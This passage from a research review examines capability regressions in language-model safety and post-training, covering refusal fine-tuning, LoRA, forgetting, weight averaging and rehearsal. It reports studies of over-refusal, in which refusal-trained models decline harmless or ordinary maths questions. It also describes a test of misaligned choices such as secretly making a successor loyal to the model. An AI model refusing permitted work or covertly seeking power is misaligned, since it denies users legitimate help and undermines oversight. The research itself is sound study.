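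The preference method here, ORPO, includes SFT on the preferred answers in its loss, so the experiment shows the benefit of adding a comparison to imitation. Sun and colleagues first tried DPO, but the share of correctly formatted answers dropped from 97% to 83%. The result for Tülu3-8B is more convincing than the one for Qwen3-8B, where the drop was only 2.2 points on average. In a related experiment by Sun and colleagues, scores on one of the seven question sets varied by about 3 points between seeds.

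All seven question sets test the skill that the training data covered, so the experiment doesn't show that preference training protects unrelated skills. In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry comparison, preference training on other models' answers harmed older skills about as much as SFT did. Sun and colleagues do show that imitating poor data can lower a score that the same data could have raised.

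### The safety tax on reasoning models

Refusal training tests more directly whether safety training reduces a model's abilities. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied SFT to s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made from an instruction-tuned Qwen model. They trained it on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, for five passes over the data.

They did this with two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the reasoning before every refusal is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" In their sample from SafeChain, an existing dataset, a DeepSeek model reasons at length about each request. They measured reasoning ability as average accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500, and harm as the share of 1,000 dangerous prompts for which another model classified the answer as harmful.

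| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SFT on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SFT on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much less safe, which is itself a regression. Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. Safety training with SafeChain lowered reasoning accuracy by only 7 points but removed about half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable, and they call it the "safety tax".

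Their results for two other models fit that conclusion less well. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA accuracy of a model distilled from DeepSeek R1 by only one percentage point, or two questions, and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the data. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points on GPQA after the same training, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since LIMO became no safer, something other than increased safety must have caused its loss of accuracy.

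The SafeChain paper reported that SafeChain made models safer and raised some of their reasoning scores. Huang and colleagues didn't reproduce that finding, but two later studies show that refusal training can leave reasoning largely intact.

### The same refusals in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether it matters who wrote the training data. They asked the model they were about to train, a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, to restate each example's reasoning and refusal in its own words. They kept the original wording when a restatement was too long or commented on the instructions. Then they trained one copy of the model on the original data and another on the restated data, with the same settings.

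The untrained model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of prompts on three safety tests.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own words | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

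Restating DirectRefusal's refusals in the model's own words cut the loss in reasoning from 39 points to 9, while safety stayed nearly the same. This suggests that refusing harmful requests did not cause most of the loss. The model's own wording may not be the only reason restating helped, because restating also replaced one repeated sentence with varied text. That could explain why STAR-1, whose reasoning was already more varied, improved by only 3.4 points.

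Xie and colleagues also examined the answers of models trained on the original data and found that they relied on stock refusals. They suggest that this is why the DirectRefusal models' answers to mathematics problems shared so few words with the starting model's. If so, the models lost some accuracy because they refused ordinary mathematics questions or skipped the necessary reasoning, not because they were unable to solve the problems. Xie and colleagues didn't report how often this happened.

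The exact scores may be unreliable. The ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 57% on MMLU-Pro but only 19% on MATH-500 in this study. This gap suggests that the grader missed correct answers in an unexpected format, and the same problem could inflate the losses after safety training. Results also seem to vary a good deal between some training runs. Xie and colleagues report accuracies of 16.4% and 29.0% for two runs with matching descriptions, both trained on 600 unaltered examples.

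### Changing fewer directions in the weights

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data as it was and limited how training could change the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, scaled by a constant α:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

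The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary fine-tuning can adjust all 16.8 million entries independently. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman reasoned that refusal depends on very few directions in a network, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many directions that reasoning may need.

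Researchers trained three models distilled from DeepSeek R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and measured safety on 310 requests that a model should refuse. They measured reasoning on mathematics, science and programming tests, averaging scores over eight answers per question. Ordinary fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at reasoning. Rank-1 LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The 14B model got slightly worse at programming and the 8B model slightly worse on AIME, while the 7B model improved across the tests.

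Xie and colleagues also had one run in which reasoning did not decline. When they combined restated data with a memory-saving form of LoRA, the share of safe answers rose to 98.7% and the average reasoning score was 59.2%, slightly above its starting level.

A small update can still cause a large loss of ability. Yuan also used LoRA, on only a quarter of the model's layers, and its sorting score still fell by 30 points. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA was no longer effective when they gave safety training to an ordinary instruction-tuned model. They explain this with a simplified linear model, in which a narrow update does the least harm to abilities that are spread over many directions. They expect reasoning to be spread out in this way, but not instruction following.

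These results weigh against assuming that the tax always occurs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as something safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause, and adds that earlier remedies still left a slight loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) more usefully defines it as the drop in reasoning after safety training, which can be zero.

Huang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman all used SFT. Large developers also use RL for safety, and experiments comparing the two suggest that RL might reduce models' other capabilities less. Two newer methods build on that idea. *SAVeR²* applies RL with verifiable rewards after a short SFT stage. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety data, and reports a favorable balance of safety and reasoning on Qwen 3 models and models distilled from DeepSeek R1.

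### Alignment material in pretraining

Another way to avoid damage from a late safety stage is to teach the behavior earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the text was added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high. Their test describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned, such as secretly making a successor system loyal to the model itself.

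On questions whose scenarios also appeared in the documents, the base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time without the added text and 9% with it. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The difference remained after SFT and DPO. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 34% without the added text and 9% with it.

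Models trained with the added documents averaged somewhat lower across seven ability tests that Tice and colleagues ran after post-training. The average was 49% without the documents, 45% with them throughout training, and 47% with them only near the end. When the documents were present throughout, about two-thirds of the decline came from two tests of fairly basic knowledge. Accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on ARC-Easy, which tests school science, and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks. Tice and colleagues describe MMLU as largely unaffected, but accuracy on it fell from 53% to 47% in both versions with documents only near the end.

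Tice and colleagues suspect that the subject of the documents had little to do with this. The developers of their main source of web text had chosen its mix to raise scores on several of these tests, so adding almost any other text might lower them. The order of the training data also differed between models. Each pretraining run was too expensive to repeat, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary by chance.

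Training a model on the same amount of synthetic text about an unrelated subject would test their explanation. Tice and colleagues trained a model on a similar number of documents about AI systems that misbehave, which would be nearly as good a comparison, but their table of ability scores omits it. The drop of 2 to 4 points is therefore an upper estimate of the loss caused by the alignment material itself, and even that estimate is based on single runs.

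Post-training also weakened the new behavior slightly, as the model trained on the documents throughout chose misaligned actions more often after SFT and DPO than before. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in the data, because the post-training examples covered toxic or dangerous requests, while their test covers deception and power-seeking by the AI system itself.

### Is it the aim or the data?

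These experiments suggest that most of the measured loss in unrelated skills comes from the style, format and quality of the training data and from how widely training changes the weights. Yuan's model lost 30 points on sorting from training that had no safety aim. When researchers still trained models to refuse harmful requests and changed only the wording or the kind of update, most of the loss in reasoning disappeared.

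The missing experiment would test whether the style of the safety data, rather than its refusals, causes the loss in reasoning. It would train a reasoning model on 1,000 harmless questions, each with one fixed sentence of reasoning and a brief answer, and compare it with a model trained on DirectRefusal. If both lost about 30 points in reasoning, the refusals themselves would explain little of the loss.

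The aim of safety training more clearly contributes to regressions when harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Xie and colleagues tested this with XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous. Their starting model answered all of these safe questions. After training on about 1,000 examples in their original wording, it answered 50% with DirectRefusal, 49% with STAR-1 and 81% with R1-ACT, whose examples teach the model to judge whether a request is harmful before replying. After training on only ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful requests, it answered 44%.

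Even this loss depends largely on the data, since a careful reader can tell that the XSTest questions are safe. Some loss is unavoidable with any dataset only when the request doesn't reveal the user's intent, as when a chemist and a poisoner type the same question. None of these studies measured how often real users send such requests.

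## Whether a lost ability is erased or only hidden

A model that starts refusing safe questions probably still has the ability to answer them. When a model starts getting mathematics problems or facts wrong, it is harder to tell whether training has erased the ability or only hidden it.

Recovery experiments can often show whether a lost ability was erased or only hidden. Researchers change the damaged model's prompt or train it briefly on something unrelated, then test it again. If the old score comes back, the ability must have survived, because a prompt doesn't change the weights and a few replies about cooking can't teach a model olympiad mathematics. For example, GPT-4o's chess ability returned with a better prompt. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) credits Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) with showing that a different prompt can restore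 capabilities that seemed lost.

Recovering a lost ability is evidence that it was only hidden. Failing to recover it is much weaker evidence that it was erased, because an untried prompt may still work. Successful recovery is also weaker evidence if the recovery training resembles the lost skill, since the model may be learning it again.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using invented people. They trained a model on the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 invented people until it could answer questions about them, then trained it on 20,000 new ones. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. The researchers then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Nobody can work out one invented person's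 birthday from another's, so the model could pass only if it still had the facts. Even when the retraining came after all the training on new people, the model answered 96% of the test questions correctly.

### Training on another model's answers

In May 2026, researchers tested whether models could recover from a regression that a developer could easily cause by accident. They trained student models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on off-model data, meaning text written by a different model. The text was a teacher model's replies to general chat prompts from the Alpaca dataset. They used LoRA for most runs and tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks.

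The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU. Some did much worse on MATH-500 and olympiad problems, though the size of the loss depended heavily on the pairing of teacher and student. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder problems. Removing the few simple math problems from Alpaca made no difference.

The damage seemed to affect extended reasoning in particular, since olympiad problems require it and an MMLU answer is a single letter. But with only 200 problems per test, a change of 4 or 5 points could easily be chance, and small losses on MMLU could have gone unnoticed.

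### Four explanations for the damage

Copying a weaker model may explain some of the students' losses, since weaker teachers tended to cause larger ones. But Qwen students also got worse after training on replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were stronger than the students. In a line fitted to all the teacher-student pairs, the loss reaches zero when the teacher scores about 13 points higher than its student, but this estimate is rough because the trend comes mostly from the Llama models.

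*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also provides evidence against the idea that weak teachers cause the loss. Qwen3.5-4B kept more of its GPQA score when it trained on text it had rewritten itself than on GPT-4.1's rewrites, and a stronger teacher didn't remove the effect. GPT-4.1's rewrites did teach the intended traits more strongly, so part of the difference in GPQA scores may come from how much the student learned.

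The student's perplexity on the teacher's text, the usual measure of how unlikely a text is under a model, only weakly predicted the losses in ability. A model that gives every token of a text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4 on that text. Training on very unlikely text might change the weights erratically, which was another possible explanation for the losses. But when the teacher wrote lists of three-digit numbers instead of chat replies, perplexity was higher and the damage much smaller.

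*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* traces forgetting to training tokens that contradict the student model's confident predictions. The number lists fit this account because the student makes no confident prediction about the next arbitrary number, so learning it does little to overturn existing predictions.

Training might also have acted like random noise in the weights, which should make a model worse in every context. To test this, the researchers trained students on an equal mix of their own answers and the teacher's, with a label in the system prompt showing whose answer each was. The students then did worse under the teacher's label but kept their ability under their own. The same weights can therefore reason well or badly depending on a label, which noise couldn't cause. The result doesn't show that ordinary off-model training is harmless, because the students' own answers may have protected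 them in these runs.

The researchers settled on a fourth explanation, that the student picks up a style of reasoning it isn't good at. Qwen models normally lay out their mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but they stopped after training on replies from a small Llama model. Their earlier RL had given them practice at solving problems in their own style but not in Llama's.

Several results support this explanation. The researchers started the damaged Qwen's answers with text that the original Qwen had written, then let the damaged model continue. These openings contain part of the solution and would help any model, so the researchers also gave them to Llama models. The damaged Qwen improved much faster than the Llama models. Qwen 3 models also lost less ability when the researchers trained them only on replies without reasoning and switched reasoning back on for the test.

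That last result may not hold for every way of leaving out the reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes small reasoning models that stopped producing valid reasoning after fine-tuning on explanations without the usual reasoning format. On a benchmark, this would look like a loss of reasoning ability, even though the models were answering without reasoning.

"Style" here has to mean more than tone. When the researchers had students write their own training answers in the voice of a pirate, the students lost little except on IFEval, which directly penalizes some features of pirate talk. Writing like a pirate need not change the order of steps in a proof. Habits that change the order or choice of steps seem more harmful. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) gives a possible example. Qwen3-8B copied DeepSeek-R1's habit of frequently branching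 into new approaches, and this may have kept it from reaching correct solutions.

### How much of the reasoning came back

The strongest evidence that the students hadn't lost their ability is that a small number of their own chat replies, written before the off-model training, usually restored their performance quickly. The replies were unrelated to the benchmarks, so they couldn't have taught the students the mathematics again.

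LoRA may make this kind of recovery easier because it adds a limited update on top of the original weights. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on the models with fewer than 100 billion weights, this time training all the weights. The Qwen students recovered completely, but the 70-billion-weight Llama model remained partly impaired.

They also gave Qwen 30B up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem. If training had only made correct answers rarer, the extra attempts should have closed most of the gap with the original model. The gap narrowed but didn't close. In 64 independent attempts, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once, but a model that solves it 1% of the time has only about a 47% chance of doing so. The remaining gap therefore suggests that on some problems the chance of a correct answer had become very small, though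 not necessarily zero.

RL on olympiad problems restored performance in some student models but not others. The failures are weak evidence of erasure, because RL can only reinforce correct answers that the model still produces, and the researchers thought better settings would have recovered more. Together, their tests show that most of the lost reasoning was hidden, though the 70-billion-parameter Llama model may be an exception.

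### Facts are hidden first and erode later

A wrong answer to a factual question is weak evidence that the fact is missing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have stored 95 to 98% of the facts tested, yet fail to recall 26 to 34% of them when answering directly. Training could therefore lower a model's factual score substantially without removing any facts.

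Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, thought they had seen erasure. They taught a model about invented people and then trained it on new ones. Performance on the first group collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the second, and they described a large part of the old knowledge as "erased". They considered whether the facts were intact and the model had only lost its way of looking them up, which depends on its attention patterns. But those patterns stayed stable, and a toy network without attention showed much the same collapse, so they concluded that learning the new facts had corrupted the stored ones. However, these results mostly rule out just one of the ways a model could lose access to a fact.

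Zucchet, Palit and colleagues later ran experiments in which a similar collapse partly reversed. They divided the possible answers, such as hometowns, into two halves and gave all the new people answers from one half. Recall of old facts with answers in the other half collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the new people alone, and then slowly declined.

For example, suppose a model scores three possible hometowns for someone from Boston, giving Boston 8, Denver 5 and Lyon 4. If all the people in the new training data come from French cities, training may add 6 to the score of every French city. The model now answers "Lyon", with a score of 10, but it still scores Boston above Denver. Subtracting the shared 6 restores the right answer. If training instead raises Denver to 9 for this one person, no shared correction will restore it.

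Palit and colleagues found both kinds of change. Subtracting the shared shift from the model's scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, which came from changes specific to each fact. They then fine-tuned the open model OLMo 2 1B on new facts about real products. Its recall of old facts kept falling during training and never recovered. But when they removed the single strongest direction from each weight update, most of the lost facts returned. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that even a steady, lasting decline can be mostly a loss of access, though it comes from one small model.

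A model may lose access to an ability long before the ability itself erodes. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a network on sequences from an invented grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only some of the rules. The network soon stopped using the other rules in its output, but it could still interpret input that followed them. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training. They saw a similar delay in a model that had learned two languages and was then trained on one.

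The time until the network stopped using the old rules was proportional to one over the learning rate, while the time until it lost the ability to interpret them was proportional to one over the learning rate squared. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time until the behavior changes and quadruples the time until the ability is lost. If a developer trains at half the rate until the same change in behavior appears, the network is only half as far towards losing the ability as it would be at the full rate.

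Some forgotten facts may be partly retained. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model invented facts, then trained it on others until it had partly forgotten the first set. Relearning the first set took about 18% fewer updates than learning new facts. Some trace of the forgotten facts had survived, but relearning them still took most of the training that new facts required.

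### What gets overwritten

Similar names make old facts more vulnerable. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of facts it already knew and facts it didn't. Its accuracy on other known facts fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy held steady, so learning the question format didn't cause the drop.

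Kaplan and colleagues then taught the model which countries a set of invented places belonged to. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of real ones, and others had random identifiers. Learning a million of these facts lowered the model's score on what it already knew by 39 points when the names were realistic, but by at most 4 when they were random identifiers. The model therefore hadn't run out of capacity, and the damage seems to come from storing new facts close to similar old ones. The researchers allow that this may have disrupted recall without erasing the old facts, but they didn't run a recovery test that could settle it.

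They also trained the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. Its factual accuracy ended 2.6 points below where it started and 7.4 points below the highest level in any of their runs. A loss of that size would be hard to detect with 200 MMLU questions, so the off-model experiments can't rule out some loss of factual knowledge alongside the damage to reasoning.

The clearest evidence that training can erase an ability comes from a model with no spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 6 million weights holds at most 3 megabytes. They trained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens, then trained it on more Spanish while penalizing changes to its predictions on text like its earlier training data. It could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.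 A model trained on far less text relative to its size could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English.

The small model couldn't do well at both languages no matter how Marek and colleagues set the penalty, so this result doesn't depend on finding the right recovery prompt. It is most relevant to small models with very long pretraining, which some developers train on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, well above the 17,000 in this experiment.

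Knowledge is hard to erase completely, even on purpose. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that retraining on 10% of the removed material was usually enough to restore performance, though this retraining may partly teach the material again. One method seemed to cause lasting loss when the retraining used only unrelated data. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), a learned prompt recovered facts that direct edits to the weights had apparently replaced. If methods designed to remove knowledge often leave it recoverable, ordinary post-training probably does too, at least in models with spare capacity.

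### Can style explain losses on both hard and easy tasks?

The off-model experiments found the largest losses in long reasoning and little change on MMLU. Yuan found nearly the reverse, a 30-point loss on a task that required only one of five labels as an answer. InstructGPT also lost points on reading questions that required answers of only a few words.

An answering style that doesn't suit the task could explain both patterns. Training on another model's chat replies changes how a student model sets out its steps, which matters a lot in a long solution, where later steps depend on earlier ones, but hardly at all when the answer is one letter. Training on long, detailed prose does the most harm when a task calls for only a label. If so, a task is vulnerable when the new style interferes with it, regardless of its difficulty. This would also help explain why on-policy data tends to do less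 damage, since a model's own answers are already in a style it can use.

Style can't explain every loss. Most of the errors on Yuan's sorting task were valid but incorrect labels. Kaplan and colleagues kept the question format the same and still found that recall of old facts got worse when they added new ones. In Chen, Razin and colleagues' experiments, a small Llama model forgot a great deal even after SFT on its own correct answers.

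Researchers could test the explanation by briefly training Yuan's model on chat replies it wrote before the preference training, with no sorting questions among them. If its sorting score returned to about 94%, the loss would come from a habit like the one in the off-model experiments. If the score stayed near 64%, that would suggest that the two regressions have different causes, though it wouldn't prove erasure.

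## Trials of methods that reduce regressions

Training a damaged model on a few of its own earlier answers often restores a lost ability, but a developer would prefer not to lose it at all. Skipping post-training would prevent every regression, and training half as long would prevent some, but the model would also learn less of the new behavior. A useful trial therefore measures both how much of the old ability a method preserves and how much of the new behavior it gives up. If a method halves both the regression and the new behavior, stopping training earlier would probably have had the same result.

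### Averaging the weights

Model averaging takes the weights from before a training stage, θ_old, and the weights from after it, θ_new, and mixes them in a fixed proportion:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

This needs no further training, and the result is a single model that costs no more to run than either of its parents.

The earlier example of a model with two weights shows how averaging can reduce a regression with little loss on the new task. Training on the new task moved a from 1 to 2 and left b at 1. The squared error rose from 0 to 1 on the old example and fell from 1 to 0 on the new one. Averaging the models from before and after training with α = 0.8 gives a = 1.8. The old error drops to 0.64 and the new one rises to 0.04, so the model regains 36% of what it lost and loses 4% of what it gained. But averaging can't reach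 a = 2 and b = 0, which solves both tasks, because b is 1 in both of the models being averaged.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested averaging on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They gave the model instruction tuning and then preference training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round of their main preference-training method, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model trained on those answers. As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French translation kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

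Lin and colleagues compared averaging to early stopping, LoRA, penalties on changes to the weights, and training the model to match its earlier predictions. All of these methods reduced both the loss of old abilities and the reward. For a given reward, averaging preserved more of the old abilities than nearly every alternative. It also did better than a stronger KL penalty when they used PPO.

Lin and colleagues tried mixing in pretraining text, which had worked for InstructGPT. It did better than averaging on reading but worse on common sense and translation, even when they used four times as much pretraining text as new text. They suggest that the sample of pretraining text was too small, since it was less than 0.2% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the pretraining data and may have contained few examples of some abilities.

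The reading tests score word overlap, as OpenAI's did, so part of the recovery on them could again come from a return to short answers. That can't explain the results on the common-sense tests, which measure accuracy.

### Different ratios for different layers

Lin and colleagues explain the success of averaging with a simplified classifier. Two models trained on related tasks rely on partly different features of the input, and any feature can mislead. The averaged model uses both sets, which are less likely to mislead it at the same time. If each model uses n features and they share n_o of them, averaging multiplies the quantity that determines accuracy by

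$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_o}}$$

This value is 1.41 if the models share no features, 1.15 if they share half, and 1 if they share all of them. Averaging brings no gain when the two tasks have nothing in common.

A language model's early layers probably do work that most tasks need, such as representing the meanings of words, so Lin and colleagues expected averaging to help most there. They divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, keeping the preference-trained weights in the other two. Averaging the first eight layers improved both the reward and the scores on old tasks. They saw the same pattern in models trained with DPO and PPO.

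Their improved method gives each of the three blocks its own ratio while holding the mean ratio fixed. It picks the ratios that make the merged model most likely to produce about 2,000 high-reward answers written by the preference-trained model, so it needs no data from the old tasks. It beat a single shared ratio. With six or nine blocks, the reward rose a little further but performance on reading tasks got worse, probably because the extra ratios overfitted the reward.

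They also applied the method to two public chat models trained with DPO, Zephyr-7B-β (based on Mistral-7B) and a version based on Gemma-7B. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4, as judge, preferred the model's answer to one from GPT-4.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Averaged by block | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
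| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Averaged by block | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All eight scores rose, but none by more than 1.5 points. The comparison leaves out the models from before DPO, so it doesn't show how much of the alignment tax the averaging recovered.

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they found reduced the alignment tax without harming alignment. By their formula, this keeps 80% of the old weights, and it would be surprising if so large a step back left alignment unharmed. They may have meant 20% of the old weights, so a developer who follows this advice should try both.

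### Why merging sometimes fails

Harmon and colleagues, however, audited released models and found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting across the pipelines they examined.

This may be because their models had moved further from their starting points. Averaging two models works when the weights between them also make a good model, which isn't guaranteed for a neural network. For example, a model that multiplies its input by a × b might be meant to return the input unchanged. The weights (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5) both do this, but their average, (0, 0), always returns zero. A short round of preference training is unlikely to move a model that far. Some models in the audit had gone through long reasoning training or a lot of extra pretraining, which could make averaging riskier.

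The audit also counted individual questions, while Lin and colleagues compared average scores. A merged model can recover its average by getting new questions right while still missing many that the old model answered correctly. Scoring the same merged models both ways would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure. There may also have been less forgetting to repair, since Harmon and colleagues found much less of it in widely used pipelines than earlier research on continual learning had reported.

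### Rehearsing old skills during RL

Developers can also keep training a model on old skills while it learns new ones, but it is hard to decide how much training each skill should get. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in models that read images as well as text.

Phan and colleagues first compared several public reasoning models with the models they came from, on tests that need little reasoning. The reasoning models were generally worse at perception and at handling distorted images. An exception was MiMo-VL-7B-RL, whose developers had used rewards for a wider range of abilities. Phan and colleagues also report a loss of faithfulness, but their tables contain no score for it.

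They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with RL on about 70,000 reasoning problems. In some runs they added rehearsal on two tasks, drawing a box around an object that a phrase describes and reading text in images. The box task rewarded overlap with the correct box, while the reading task used SFT because not every skill suits a reward.

The table shows four of the nine tests. LISA tests whether a model can locate a described object, and OCRBench v2 tests whether it can read text in images. MMMU-Pro contains questions from many academic subjects, and MathVerse contains mathematics problems with diagrams.

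| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 65.1 | 39.5 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| Rehearsal, equal weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| The same with a KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| Smaller rehearsal set | 64.8 | 35.5 | 31.9 | 37.6 |
| Rehearsal, adjusted weights | 67.2 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 40.8 |

Rehearsal with equal weights prevented the 7.6-point loss on LISA, but the model learned less mathematics. Adding a KL penalty slowed the learning further and gave no additional benefit on LISA, though it helped with reading text.

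Phan and colleagues call their own method RECAP. It adjusts the weight of each objective as training proceeds. For every objective, it compares the average loss over the last ten steps (μ) with the average over the ten steps before that (μ′), and measures how much the loss fluctuates (σ):

$$c = \frac{\mu'}{\mu} \qquad i = \frac{\sigma}{\mu+\mu'} \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{K\,e^{(c_k+i_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(c_j+i_j)/T}}$$

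Here λ_k is the weight of objective k, K is the number of objectives, and a higher T makes the weights more equal. The aim is to stop putting effort into objectives the model has already mastered. The usual example is answer format, which models learn within about the first 50 steps.

The adjustment is small. Suppose that format has stopped improving and is stable (c = 1, i = 0), while accuracy has stopped improving but still fluctuates (c = 1, i = 0.3). With only these two objectives and the published setting of T = 5, their weights are 0.97 and 1.03. It is a little surprising that such small changes would add almost five points on MathVerse. The weights can differ more early in training, which may explain some of the gain, but the tables give no error ranges, so chance may explain some of it too. In a smaller experiment, making the weights more unequal (T = 1) lowered four of the six scores.

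The rule can also give less weight to a skill that the model is forgetting. If the loss on an old skill rises from 0.5 to 0.6, c falls to 0.83, and even with the fluctuation term added, that skill gets less weight than one whose loss hasn't changed. So the protection seems to come mostly from the rehearsal itself, and the adjusted weights mainly help the model learn the new task at the same time.

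It is also unclear how far the protection extends beyond the skills in the rehearsal data. The LISA test closely resembles the box task the models had practiced. The rehearsal data also covered reading text, yet with equal weights the OCRBench score fell, and with the smaller rehearsal set it fell further than with no rehearsal.

Calculating the weights added no measurable time, but the developer has to find data for every skill worth keeping and devote part of the training to it. As a side effect, the average reasoning text on the training problems shrank from 67 words to 27 without a loss of accuracy.

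### Choosing preference pairs that do less harm

A developer can instead leave out the training data that causes the most damage. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) give each preference pair a risk score and run DPO only on the lowest-scoring 5%.

Much of the score depends on the difference between the original model's average log-probability per token for the two answers. If the average is already much higher for the preferred answer, training on the pair teaches the model little but still changes its weights. If it is much higher for the rejected answer, reversing that preference takes a large change. The score also penalizes differences in length, because DPO adds up log-probabilities over all tokens and a much longer answer can dominate the update regardless of its quality. It also penalizes pairs whose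 vocabulary resembles that of general-ability tests.

To check these ideas, Kim and colleagues sorted Anthropic's preference pairs by each part of the score and trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 separately on each fifth of the data. They measured the average drop in performance on five tests: MMLU, IFEval, HumanEval, school science and grade-school mathematics. The model lost 0.08 points after training on the fifth with the least risky probability differences, and 3.48 points after training on the riskiest fifth, from which it also learned less about the preferences. When the pairs were sorted by length, the drop rose unevenly from 0.38 to 2.19 points. Vocabulary had no clear effect on forgetting, but the model learned less from pairs that resembled the general tests.

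The main results compare training on all the pairs, on a random 5% and on the selected 5%. "Loss" is the average fall on the five tests and "gain" is the rise in preference accuracy, both in percentage points. Preference accuracy is the share of unseen pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability.

| Model and data | All pairs: loss | All pairs: gain | Random 5%: loss | Random 5%: gain | Selected 5%: loss | Selected 5%: gain |
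|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 | 3.76 | 2.09 | 3.16 | 0.86 | 4.61 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.93 | 10.82 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 | 3.33 | 1.13 | 1.92 | 0.38 | 3.39 |
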